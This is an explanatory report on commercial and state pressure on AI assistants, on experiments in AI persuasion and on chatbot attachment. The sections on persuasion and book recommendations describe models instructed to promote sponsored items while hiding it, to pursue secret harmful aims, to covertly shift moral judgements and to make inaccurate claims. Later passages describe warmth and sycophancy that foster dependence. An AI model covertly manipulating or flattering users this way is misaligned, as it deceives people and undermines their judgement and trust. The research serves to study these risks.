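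Ad formats have moved closer to the conversation. In September OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which let a user who clicks an ad chat with an agent that a business sponsors (OpenAI, *Reimagining advertising with AI*). In October it added picture ads that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image. It has also said it will explore "more native ways" for businesses to deal with users. The Next Web (2026) warned in April that an ad in the form of a dialogue could blur the line between paid and unpaid content more effectively than anything Google or Meta had tried. Pixel Envy's *Ads in Artificial Intelligence*, a critical blog post, argues that the line is already faint because only a grey background and the word "Sponsored" mark an ad. OpenAI reports no loss of trust among users, but it relies on its own measures.

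Operators can get models to favour a sponsor by asking them to. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which an operator nudged 23 leading models towards a sponsored flight. Most recommended it, although it cost about twice as much as the alternative. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated the test and found that users could defeat the nudge in 12 models with a short request for a table, though this only helps users who think to ask. The experiment shows what an operator could do with a few lines of instructions, but nothing suggests that OpenAI has done it. After press reports in December 2025 that OpenAI's models could give priority to sponsored content, the head of its applications business publicly promised that ads would not influence answers, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* (2026).

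Outsiders can partly test OpenAI's promise, because the more expensive plans have no ads. If ChatGPT recommended advertisers' products more often to users on plans with ads than to users on plans without them, that would be strong evidence that OpenAI had broken it. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that OpenAI had kept it, because the plans may run different models and a preference that came from training would show up on both kinds of plan.

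Privacy promises also need testing, since companies can use what they learn from conversations to choose ads elsewhere. *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan and Vekaria, 2026) recorded the data that 20 popular chatbots sent while a tester entered a sensitive prompt. Seventeen shared information with at least one other company. Fifteen sent conversation addresses or identifiers to advertising, analytics or social media firms, and three sent readable parts of the conversation to a Microsoft service that replays visits to a website.

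### Governments as a second source of pressure

An owner may also shape answers because a state requires it. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require companies that serve the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values" and to prevent content that incites subversion or harms national unity. Under a technical standard of February 2024, a model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a bank of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a bank of permitted ones. Many of the permitted questions are about China's politics and history, so a company can't comply by having its model avoid those subjects altogether.

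These rules also affect people outside China, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. DeepSeek's models tend to refuse questions about the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, or to repeat the official position, and some of this behaviour remains in copies that people run on their own computers. But anyone with a copy can retrain it, which only the owning company can do with a closed model. Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained DeepSeek-R1 and released a version without the restrictions in February 2025.

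The United States has used its purchasing power instead. Under President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, of 23 July 2025, federal agencies may buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models must not favour. It is far milder than the Chinese rules because it doesn't restrict what companies sell to anyone else, and a company can meet part of the requirement by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results. But neutrality has no agreed measure, so officials have considerable freedom to decide who has failed. A company that wants federal contracts may also find it simpler to adjust one model for all its customers than to maintain two.

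### Can an owner avoid choosing?

The owners' best defence is that they can't avoid shaping what an assistant says. Somebody has to decide how cautiously it discusses symptoms and which of a thousand pages about a strike it reads first. If a company left these decisions to the people who rate the assistant's answers, the raters' opinions would shape it instead. Newspapers and textbook publishers make similar choices, and few people think that making them is in itself an abuse.

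The complaint should therefore be about choices that owners hide, or that benefit owners at the user's expense. Published principles help because a critic can object to a particular rule or point to an answer that breaks it. OpenAI's promise about ads is useful for the same reason, because if the company breaks it, people will know exactly what it had promised.

Publishing a system prompt is a weaker safeguard against influences outside the prompt. When Grok 4 began consulting Musk's posts, outsiders could see that its system prompt did not instruct it to, but they had to rely on xAI to explain why it did.

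## How far can an assistant move people's beliefs and choices?

The owner of an assistant gains little by slanting its answers if users ignore the slant. To test whether they ignore it, researchers have instructed models to push people towards an opinion, a purchase or a moral judgement, then compared these people with others whom no model had tried to persuade.

### How researchers measure persuasion

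The largest project of this kind is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults each talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants first rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. The model then spent an average of nine minutes arguing for a position the researchers had chosen, and participants rated the statement again.

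The researchers took the average final rating of these people and subtracted the average final rating of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. If the two averages were 59.4 and 50, the effect would be 9.4 percentage points, which is about what a typical version of the experiment produced. They needed the control group because ratings can drift when people answer the same question twice. An average effect of 9.4 points could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people changed their minds completely.

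Conversations persuaded people more than written messages did. Talking with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved people 10.5 points, while reading a 200-word message it had written moved them 6.9. For GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, the difference was 2.9 points. A month after a single short conversation with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained.

### Training matters more than size

If persuasiveness depended mainly on a model's size, only the richest companies could own the most persuasive models. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that larger models tend to be more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in compute, the amount of calculation used in pre-training, was associated with a gain of 1.59 points. If that trend held, a model trained with a hundred times the compute of the leading models of 2025 would gain 3.19 points.

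The study also compared two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which are thought to be the same size and to differ only in their post-training. The newer one was 3.50 points more persuasive. To get the same gain from compute alone, a company would need about

10^(3.50 ÷ 1.59) = 10^2.2 ≈ 160

times as much of it. This is a rough figure, because it extends a straight line far beyond the data, and the link between size and persuasiveness was unreliable among the commercial models. Even so, an ordinary update to a product made more difference than a vast increase in spending on computers would be expected to make.

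A company can therefore make its assistant much more persuasive without changing the assistant's name, size or anything else that users would notice, and it could do so by accident. The study contains no evidence that OpenAI was trying to make GPT-4o better at changing people's political views.

Training models specifically to persuade also increased their effect. The researchers built a second model to predict how far each reply would shift the other person's views. At every turn, the system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.32 points to the effect of open-weight models, but only 0.63 on average to that of commercial ones. The method made a model small enough to run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

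The large companies therefore have no monopoly on persuasive models, but they do have an audience. A political group with a persuasive model must find people willing to talk to it, whereas hundreds of millions of people already bring their questions to ChatGPT.

Knowing more about the person made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave some models a participant's first rating and the reasons for it, and trained others on details such as age, sex and party. On average this added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than one point. An assistant that has stored years of someone's conversations would know much more, and the experiments don't rule out that this would make a bigger difference.

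### Facts, true and false

The models followed one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, or presenting facts and evidence. Presenting facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to moral values did worse than the bare instruction. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion.

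Many of these claims were false. The researchers used an AI system to check 466,769 of them, after confirming that its ratings largely agreed with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81 per cent were accurate. But when they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, its accuracy fell from 78 to 62 per cent. That version was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the one it replaced.

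Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would shift people's views by 15.9 points overall, and by 26.1 points among those who had disagreed at the start. Such a model would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16 per cent of them inaccurate. That is roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one.

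The false claims don't seem to be why the models are persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors are more likely a by-product of making so many claims so quickly.

### People against models

Human persuaders are a useful comparison because societies already have experience with them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of people who had the same task and typed to the same kind of participant. One group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000.

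| Persuader | Effect on opinions |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Top tenth of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | 13 to 14 points |
| AI held to human speed and length | 9.7 points |

The debaters received about eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They seemed to improve a little, though the gain could have been due to chance, and they remained about four points behind the AI.

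The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters and tied with them when the researchers limited it to about 50 words and made it wait as long as a debater would. Without those limits, it produced nearly 300 words almost at once, while a debater typically took a minute and a half to write 54. So it was no better than a trained human at choosing what to say in 50 words, but it could say much more. Ordinary assistants have this advantage in every conversation, because people use them for long, immediate answers. The experiments were all in text, however, and debaters might do better face to face.

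### From opinions to actions

People often say they agree with something and then do nothing about it, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant going to a separate website, entering a name and email address, and agreeing to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. In two experiments with a total of 14,779 people, a conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points, compared with people who had discussed something neutral.

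The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were different from those that got the most people to sign a petition. Presenting facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures, though it still raised the share of people who signed by 16.2 percentage points. A mixture of all the strategies raised it the most, by 23.7 points. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mostly from people who already did.

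An assistant's owner could therefore influence politics without changing anyone's mind. If the assistant encouraged one side's supporters to sign, donate or vote, and only answered the other side's questions, an opinion survey would show nothing unusual. The experiments don't show how much influence this would give the owner, since signing a petition takes only a minute or two. But in one comparison by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate money to Save the Children.

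### Choosing a book

Commercial persuasion can be harder to spot, because people who ask for a recommendation don't expect an argument. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose one of 5,495 real titles to receive after the study. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked with one of five leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and two Chinese developers. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books people saw as "sponsored", so about 20 per cent of people would have picked a sponsored book by chance.

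| How people found books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books shown first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to promote them and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

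The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually promoted. People who noticed no promotion scored zero, and they account for most of the low scores. When the model promoted books without labelling them, only 22.3 per cent of people reported any bias, but those who did usually named the right books.

Moving from a search page to a chat alone made little difference. The second and third rows differ by 34.4 percentage points, so about one person in three chose a sponsored book because of what the model said about it. All five models had similar effects. These results support keeping advertisements out of the answer itself, as OpenAI promises to do in ChatGPT, because position alone changed few people's choices.

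Hiding the promotion made it less effective, but people still chose sponsored books far more often than when the model described every book neutrally. Only 14.6 per cent noticed any bias. An owner that cared about its reputation might well accept fewer sales to reduce the chance of being discovered.

Participants could later swap their book for one dollar. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups, which suggests that the choices were not careless. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in each group that had faced active promotion.

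The models may have created real enthusiasm for books people would otherwise have passed over. They may also have done little harm, since the sponsored books were chosen at random from titles that matched the person's request and were probably as good as the rest. Real sponsorship isn't random, because a manufacturer is most likely to pay for promotion where it earns a lot on each sale or where its product would not sell well on its merits. Ruth's washing machine also costs far more than an e-book.

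### Why the labels did little

Labels and a warning lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was about a sixth of what the promotion had added and was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the word "Sponsored" but did not discount the model's advice because of it. The label showed that the book was sponsored, but not that the model's reasons for recommending it were sales talk.

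The models' wording suggests a further explanation. The models praised the sponsored books lavishly and linked them to the reader's tastes, but the techniques that best predicted success were adding caveats to the other books or describing them flatly in a few words. The researchers did not control which techniques the models used, so this is a correlation. If it reflects a real effect, a label was never likely to help much, because it appeared on the sponsored book while much of the persuasion took place in the descriptions of the unlabelled books. The labels did not change the models' behaviour either, except that some models occasionally presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

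Labeling an advertisement works better on a search page or in a newspaper, where a reader can skip the advertisement and read the rest. Someone who skipped the sponsored book in this chat would still have been reading an advertiser's account of the competing books.

### Advice with a hidden aim

A company might also want users to spend more time with its assistant, hand over more data or believe something about the world. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested aims like these on 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o. Some got an assistant with a secret harmful aim, others got one with a secret aim that was good for them, and others got ordinary advice. Before and after the conversation, they rated a related statement, such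 as that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the investments are risky.

The odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high among people whose assistant had a harmful aim (an odds ratio of 2.01). If half of the people would have moved that way anyway, doubling the odds from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1 would raise the share to two-thirds. The odds ratio is the study's best measure of how steered conversations differed from the rest. The study also reports that ratings moved by 15.8 points on average, but that figure includes people who had ordinary conversations and counts movement in either direction, so it does not measure the effect of steering.

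The researchers also tried four existing methods for detecting manipulative language on the same conversations. Almost none of the scores were related to how far people's beliefs moved, and the strongest correlation was 0.14. An auditor who searched an assistant's answers for guilt trips and false urgency could therefore pass conversations that had changed people's beliefs a lot.

Moral judgements may also be open to influence. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people, mostly in their early twenties, rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a nine-point scale. Each person discussed four cases with a chatbot that was secretly trying to change their rating and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral subjects.

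| Chatbot's aim | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter judgement (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| More lenient judgement (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| None (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Two weeks later, the chatbot had made people's judgements about half a point more lenient, allowing for the small drift after neutral conversations. It made judgements about one and a half points stricter when it pushed the other way, but in a smaller group. People found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which suggests that they had not noticed that one was influencing their judgements.

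These results may partly reflect regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme ratings to move towards the middle when people answer a second time. The chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below, so regression would move ratings in the same direction as its arguments. The neutral cases are a weak check on this because their ratings started near the middle on average. Teng and colleagues say that a further analysis ruled this explanation out, but a larger experiment that randomly assigned the direction of each argument would be more convincing. They also describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, although the ratings straight after the conversation and at the follow-up did not differ significantly. The effect was also inconsistent for a closely related question, how severely the person should be punished.

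### Help with writing

In all of these experiments, people were asking for information or discussing a subject, but an assistant can also influence someone who only wants help finishing a sentence. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two experiments in which over 2,500 people wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some had an AI writing aid that the researchers had biased towards one side. When a participant typed "In my view", the aid might offer to complete the sentence with an argument against the death penalty.

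People who saw the suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a scale from 1 to 5. That is about an eighth of the range, similar to the effect of a persuasive conversation on the 100-point scale, though the two scales are not strictly comparable. People who accepted none of the suggestions also moved toward the AI's position, so reading them must have been enough. About three-quarters of the people who saw the suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

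Warnings failed here too. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the team had tried telling people about the bias before and after they wrote, and that "nothing helped". Like the labels on the books, these warnings left people to correct for an influence without knowing how large it was or where it lay. Ruth might know that her writing aid leans one way and still be unable to tell which of her sentences it had changed.

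### From experiments to ordinary life

These studies show what models can do when told to persuade, but not how often assistants persuade people in ordinary use. Several features of the experiments probably also make the effects look larger than they would be in practice.

The participants were paid, so someone who would normally close the window after two lines about housing policy stayed for nine minutes, and the models were most persuasive in long conversations full of facts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues consider this perhaps the most important limit on their findings. Keeping people talking without paying them is a serious obstacle for a political campaign with a chatbot, but a smaller one for an assistant, because its users start the conversation themselves. Most of them, however, come for help with a letter or a recipe, not for a debate.

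Participants also heard only one side of one question. Salvi and colleagues even asked people not to look the books up on the web. Outside an experiment, Ruth might mention the rail strike to a colleague who takes the union's side, or read a bad review of the washing machine. Other views can protect people only if they hear them, and someone who relies on one assistant for most questions hears fewer.

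The stakes were also low. People lose nothing by changing a number on a scale, and some may have done it out of politeness. The petitions and donations are evidence that politeness wasn't the only reason, but they were small commitments. Nobody has shown that a conversation with an AI can easily change a belief on which someone's job, marriage or faith depends.

Other features could make the experiments underestimate the effect. Most of them tested a single session with an unfamiliar system, while an assistant's users come back to one they have learned to trust. How much repetition adds depends on whether the part of a shift that survives the first month goes on fading. Suppose an assistant moves someone 10 points in each monthly conversation and 40 per cent of each shift is left a month later. If what remains keeps shrinking at that rate, the total before each new conversation levels off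 at

10 × 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 6.7 points.

If the surviving 4 points are permanent, a year of conversations would add 48. Neither assumption is realistic, since people's views can only shift so far and repeated arguments lose their force. But the total could differ as widely as 7 and 48 points depending on how the effects of repeated conversations add up, which an experiment with one conversation can't measure.

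### Correcting false beliefs

An assistant's ability to change minds can also help correct mistaken beliefs. In the 2024 paper *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 then responded to those specific reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction had not faded two months later. Psychologists had often supposed that such beliefs meet emotional needs and that evidence does little to change them.

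The political effects had mostly faded after one month. One possible reason for the difference is that people who change their minds about housing policy soon hear good arguments for their old view again, while people who give up a conspiracy theory may find only arguments they have already seen answered.

The size of a persuasion effect is a poor measure of harm. People in these experiments changed their views most when they were given facts, and most of the facts were accurate. Someone who changes her mind because she has learned something true that she could look up has used her judgement. Some of the persuasion measured in the political experiments was surely of this kind.

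Later experiments showed that a model can also argue people into conspiracy theories, though much less easily when it is instructed to be accurate. A person cannot easily tell from the conversation whether it is correcting or misleading her. Even honest correction can have a downside, since people who had an AI's help recognising false content later did worse at recognising it on their own.

An instruction to be accurate protects people best where nearly all the evidence is on one side, as with most conspiracy theories. It would do much less when people ask about a rail strike or which washing machine to buy, because an assistant's owner can mislead them by choosing which true things it mentions. The models that promoted certain books mostly did so by giving other books less attention and more caveats, and rarely invented anything. In the political experiments, too, false claims did not make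 a model more persuasive after accounting for the total number of claims. An owner could therefore forbid its assistant to say anything untrue, and the assistant would still keep most of its power to persuade.

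## Can people become addicted to AI assistants?

A persuasive political conversation with an AI loses more than half its effect within a month, so an owner who wants lasting influence needs people to keep coming back. Some people describe their chatbot use much as others describe gambling. Most of them were using companion or role-play apps, which offer simulated partners and fictional characters, rather than asking an assistant for facts or advice. Researchers have found a milder pattern among ordinary users, in which people grow attached to a friendly AI while enjoying it less.

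### What counts as addiction?

The main diagnostic manuals do not list addiction to AI, so researchers usually borrow the criteria for video games. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets. In the World Health Organization's manual, ICD-11, the disorder has three features, usually present over 12 months: impaired control over gaming, giving it priority over other interests and daily activities, and continuing despite the harm it does. The American Psychiatric Association's manual, DSM-5, lists nine signs and requires at least five within 12 months. The signs include tolerance (needing more of the activity to get the same satisfaction) and withdrawal (distress when the activity is unavailable).

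Neither manual sets a number of hours that counts as addiction. A translator who works with an assistant all day and easily stops at six o'clock is a heavy user. If she could no longer translate without it, she would also rely on it for her work, and if she would be sad to lose it, she is attached to it. None of this amounts to addiction unless she has trouble controlling her use and the rest of her life suffers. Ruth would come much closer to what clinicians mean by addiction if she decided to stop discussing her sister with her assistant after ten at night, broke that rule most nights for a year, and was often too tired to teach.

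Research often confuses these conditions. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that many defined one thing and measured another. It sorted the measures into compulsive use, overreliance on AI for thinking, and emotional dependence. Almost all the studies were surveys, most questioned people only once, and more than half used college or university students.

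People also use the word "dependent" differently from how the questionnaires define it. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026), 74 of 290 young American adults said they felt dependent on chatbots but did not score as dependent on existing scales. Participants associated dependence with constant use, saving effort and handing over tasks, and they worried about losing abilities and confidence. The typical person who felt dependent did not use chatbots to manage their feelings. A questionnaire about cravings would miss this kind of dependence, which is closer to the loss of skill that some cancer specialists noticed after a year of working with AI.

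### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking an experience (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to seek it out or continue it). The two usually rise and fall together, so someone who gets bored with a game plays it less. But in addiction, people can strongly want something they no longer like much, as when a smoker craves cigarettes she hardly enjoys any more.

This separation of wanting from liking is a warning sign because people give up most things when they get bored of them. Someone who still wants to do something she no longer enjoys has to make a deliberate effort to stop, and the activity may take up time she would rather spend on something else.

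But wanting something that has become less exciting can also be healthy. A couple married for 30 years may feel less of a thrill than they did at first and still be miserable apart, because the marriage benefits them in many other ways. So to tell whether an attachment is harmful, researchers also need to know whether it benefits the person.

### A month with a warm or cold AI

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether liking and wanting separate when people talk regularly to a friendly AI. The researchers used Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, and varied how much it tried to form a relationship with the user. At its warmest, the model joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed interest in the user, while at its coldest it was formal and impersonal.

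A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a further list, *v*, that captures the difference between warm and cold replies, and added a multiple of it while the model was running:

adjusted numbers = original numbers + λ*v*.

Setting λ to 0 leaves the model unchanged, while +1 makes it warmest and −1 makes it coldest. The researchers used five settings, as a drug trial tests several doses. Written instructions could also have made the model warmer, but participants might have overridden them by asking it to behave differently.

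The study consisted of two randomised trials. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics, and gave the model a memory of earlier conversations for only some of them. The table compares warm and cold versions of the model in the main trial, mostly on scales from 0 to 100.

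| Measure | Warm compared with cold | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | 11 points higher at first | Advantage fell to 4 points by session 20 |
| How helpful it was | No significant difference | Difference stayed about the same |
| Feeling understood by it | 10 points higher | Fell for everyone, faster with warm versions |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6 points higher | Rose for everyone, faster with warm versions |
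| Wish for AI companionship in future | 6 points higher | Measured only at the start and end |
| Emotional and social health | No measurable difference | Measured only at the start and end |

The warm versions lost most of their advantage, partly because people tired of them and partly because people came to like the cold ones. Meanwhile, people grew sadder about conversations ending, especially with the warm versions, so they were starting to want the warm versions more while liking them less. The warm versions also briefly improved people's mood after each conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month and did not lead to better emotional health, less loneliness or stronger social ties.

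Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5, below the warmest setting. People liked the warmest version less, perhaps because they found extravagant emotion from a machine unsettling. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they were becoming warmer. The typical 2025 model behaved like Llama at about λ = 0.28. This put ordinary assistants closer to the setting that produced the most attachment than to the coldest one, although most were not designed as companions.

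People's reactions varied more than the averages show. For 45 per cent of people, liking and wanting rose together, and for 18 per cent they fell together. Another 14 per cent came to like the AI more without wanting it more. The remaining 23 per cent wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers call a sign of dependency forming. They estimate that a warm version produces one more such case for every 23 people who use it instead of a cold one. From their figures, that is a rise from about 21 to 25 per cent, so most of these cases would have occurred with a cold version too. Some may also reflect ordinary variation in people's ratings. The increase is one case for every 11 people when warm versions discussing personal matters are compared with cold ones discussing politics.

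These results do not show that any of these people were addicted. The researchers decided when and for how long people talked, so they could not observe whether anyone talked more than they had intended. The rise in sadness also came mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose access. At the end, 44 per cent chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, but overall people did so about as often with cold versions as with warm ones. The strongest evidence is that people became attached to the AI without any benefit that the researchers could measure, at least over a month.

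### Do attached people lose control?

In another four-week trial, published in 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Voice seemed to ease loneliness at first, but the advantage faded among people who used the chatbot heavily. Milton and colleagues note that longer use was also associated with more loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use. But participants chose how long to talk, so lonely or dependent people may have talked more.

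A smaller study, *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025), found that people can grow more attached to an AI without becoming more dependent on it. It asked 89 people to discuss personal matters with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot or Pi for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, while another 60 used technology as usual. Attachment to the AI rose by 33 percentage points in the group asked to have daily conversations. Neither group reported a measurable rise in dependence, which the questionnaire defined by signs such as excessive use, withdrawal and loss of control.

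Five weeks may be too short for a habit to become a problem, so Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, surveyed 114 of the same people a year later. They asked about AI use that is hard to regulate and interferes with other parts of life. Only seven people scored above the midpoint of the scale, and nobody's average answer was as high as "somewhat agree". The people who had been told to confide in an AI for five weeks did not report significantly more problems than the others.

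People with stronger motives for using AI at the end of the original study had more problematic use a year later, whether they had wanted information, entertainment, company or escape. Using AI to cope with feelings and difficulties accounted for more of this link than frequency of use did. Suh and colleagues suggest that companies should watch for a shift towards emotional use instead of just counting hours. But an overlap between the measures weakens this result. The researchers measured emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, and the scale for problematic use also covers turning to AI to relieve anxiety or helplessness, so the two would be related to some extent even if emotional use did no harm.

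The follow-up may also have missed some of the people most at risk. The 35 people who did not return were more impulsive than those who did, and more of them had reported a mental health condition at the start (74 per cent, compared with 47 per cent). Even so, the results count against the idea that confiding in an assistant for a few weeks commonly leads to addiction.

### People who use AI for company

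Users of companion apps are more likely to be attached. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, an app where people talk with characters that they or other users have designed. Only 12 per cent gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51 per cent described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Participants sought emotional or social support in 80 per cent of the conversations that 237 of them shared with the researchers.

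People who used chatbots more intensively reported higher wellbeing overall, although the measure of intensity included pride in using them and so partly measured satisfaction. At the same level of intensity, people who used chatbots for companionship reported lower wellbeing than others. This held whether the researchers identified companionship use from people's stated reasons for using chatbots, their descriptions of the chatbot or their conversations with it. The link was stronger among people who used chatbots more intensively or disclosed more about themselves, but only when the researchers relied on stated reasons.

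Stanford University's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026), a press release about this research, describes people with few friends as feeling lonelier after seeking support from chatbots. But the survey did not follow people over time, so it can't show whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first. People with fewer close friends were more likely to use chatbots for company, and people who were already unhappy may have been too. Zhang and colleagues found no sign that AI companionship made up for having few close friends.

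*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes another study, which followed more than 2,000 adults in four English-speaking countries for a year. People who used chatbots more tended to be lonelier later, and people who were lonelier tended to use chatbots more later. This cycle could sustain itself, but 404 Media reports that both effects were small. The same laboratory ran an experiment in which students regularly texted either a supportive chatbot or a randomly chosen person. Only texting a person significantly reduced loneliness. Chatbots may therefore be a poor remedy for loneliness, even if they do little to cause it.

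### The case against "ChatGPT addiction"

*People are not becoming "AIholic"* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) argues that researchers have been too quick to talk about addiction. At least four questionnaires measure addiction to ChatGPT, and all adapt the criteria for drug and alcohol disorders. According to the paper, this method can make almost any popular activity look like a disorder. People think about their work when away from it, feel restless when they cannot do it and use it to take their minds off other things, but few need treatment for it. The paper requires convincing evidence of harmful consequences, impaired control, distress and trouble functioning in daily life, and finds none in the research on chatbots.

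They also point out that new technologies have often caused moral panics, and that a false diagnosis can lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of useful tools. For instance, a student who needs help with her workload might instead get treatment for addiction to the software she uses to keep up.

To supply the missing evidence, Shen and colleagues analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments in which people said they were addicted to an AI chatbot. Of the 197 that mentioned symptoms, 55 per cent described a chatbot dominating the person's thoughts or behaviour, and 32 per cent described it interfering with work, study or other parts of life. In 23 per cent, the person had tried and failed to cut down, and in 19 per cent, they felt bad when they could not use the chatbot. One person kept deleting the app and downloading it again, and said that doing anything else caused physical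 pain in the chest.

These reports are evidence against the claim that nobody has shown impaired control or harm. They cannot show how common either is, because the researchers searched for people who called themselves addicted, and no clinician examined them. They also provide little evidence about ordinary assistants. Of the 224 reports the researchers could classify, 125 were about people absorbed in role-play and 86 were about people who had formed a bond with a simulated companion. Only 13 were about people who compulsively asked questions and followed up the answers, which is the closest to what Ruth does with her assistant.

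*Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou et al., 2026) used 248,830 Reddit posts to study the roles that AI companions play in people's lives. Signs of disruption to daily life or relationships were more common with AI coaches and guardians than with other roles, while romantic partners were more often associated with strong attachment. The researchers inferred all of this from what people wrote, so the findings are a reason to study AI coaches more closely, but they don't show that coaching is more addictive than romance.

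OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users in a given week showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment, such as attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. That would be 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it reported that month. Because the estimate comes from ChatGPT's owner and is based only on conversations, it may be too high or too low. Still, it suggests that the critics are right about most users, and that a condition too rare to appear in a study of 114 people could affect a great many.

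### Training on what people like today

Companies can produce attachment without aiming for it. The people whose preferences guide post-training usually judge answers one at a time or after a short conversation. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm versions were 11 points more engaging in the first session but only about 7 points more on average over the month. A company that compared versions after one session would overestimate how much people would keep enjoying the warm ones. It would also learn nothing about sadness at parting, which takes longer to develop.

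Sycophancy can get into a model in the same way, and flattery can also bring people back. One Reddit user in the study by Shen and colleagues had low self-esteem and got hooked on a chatbot's constant compliments.

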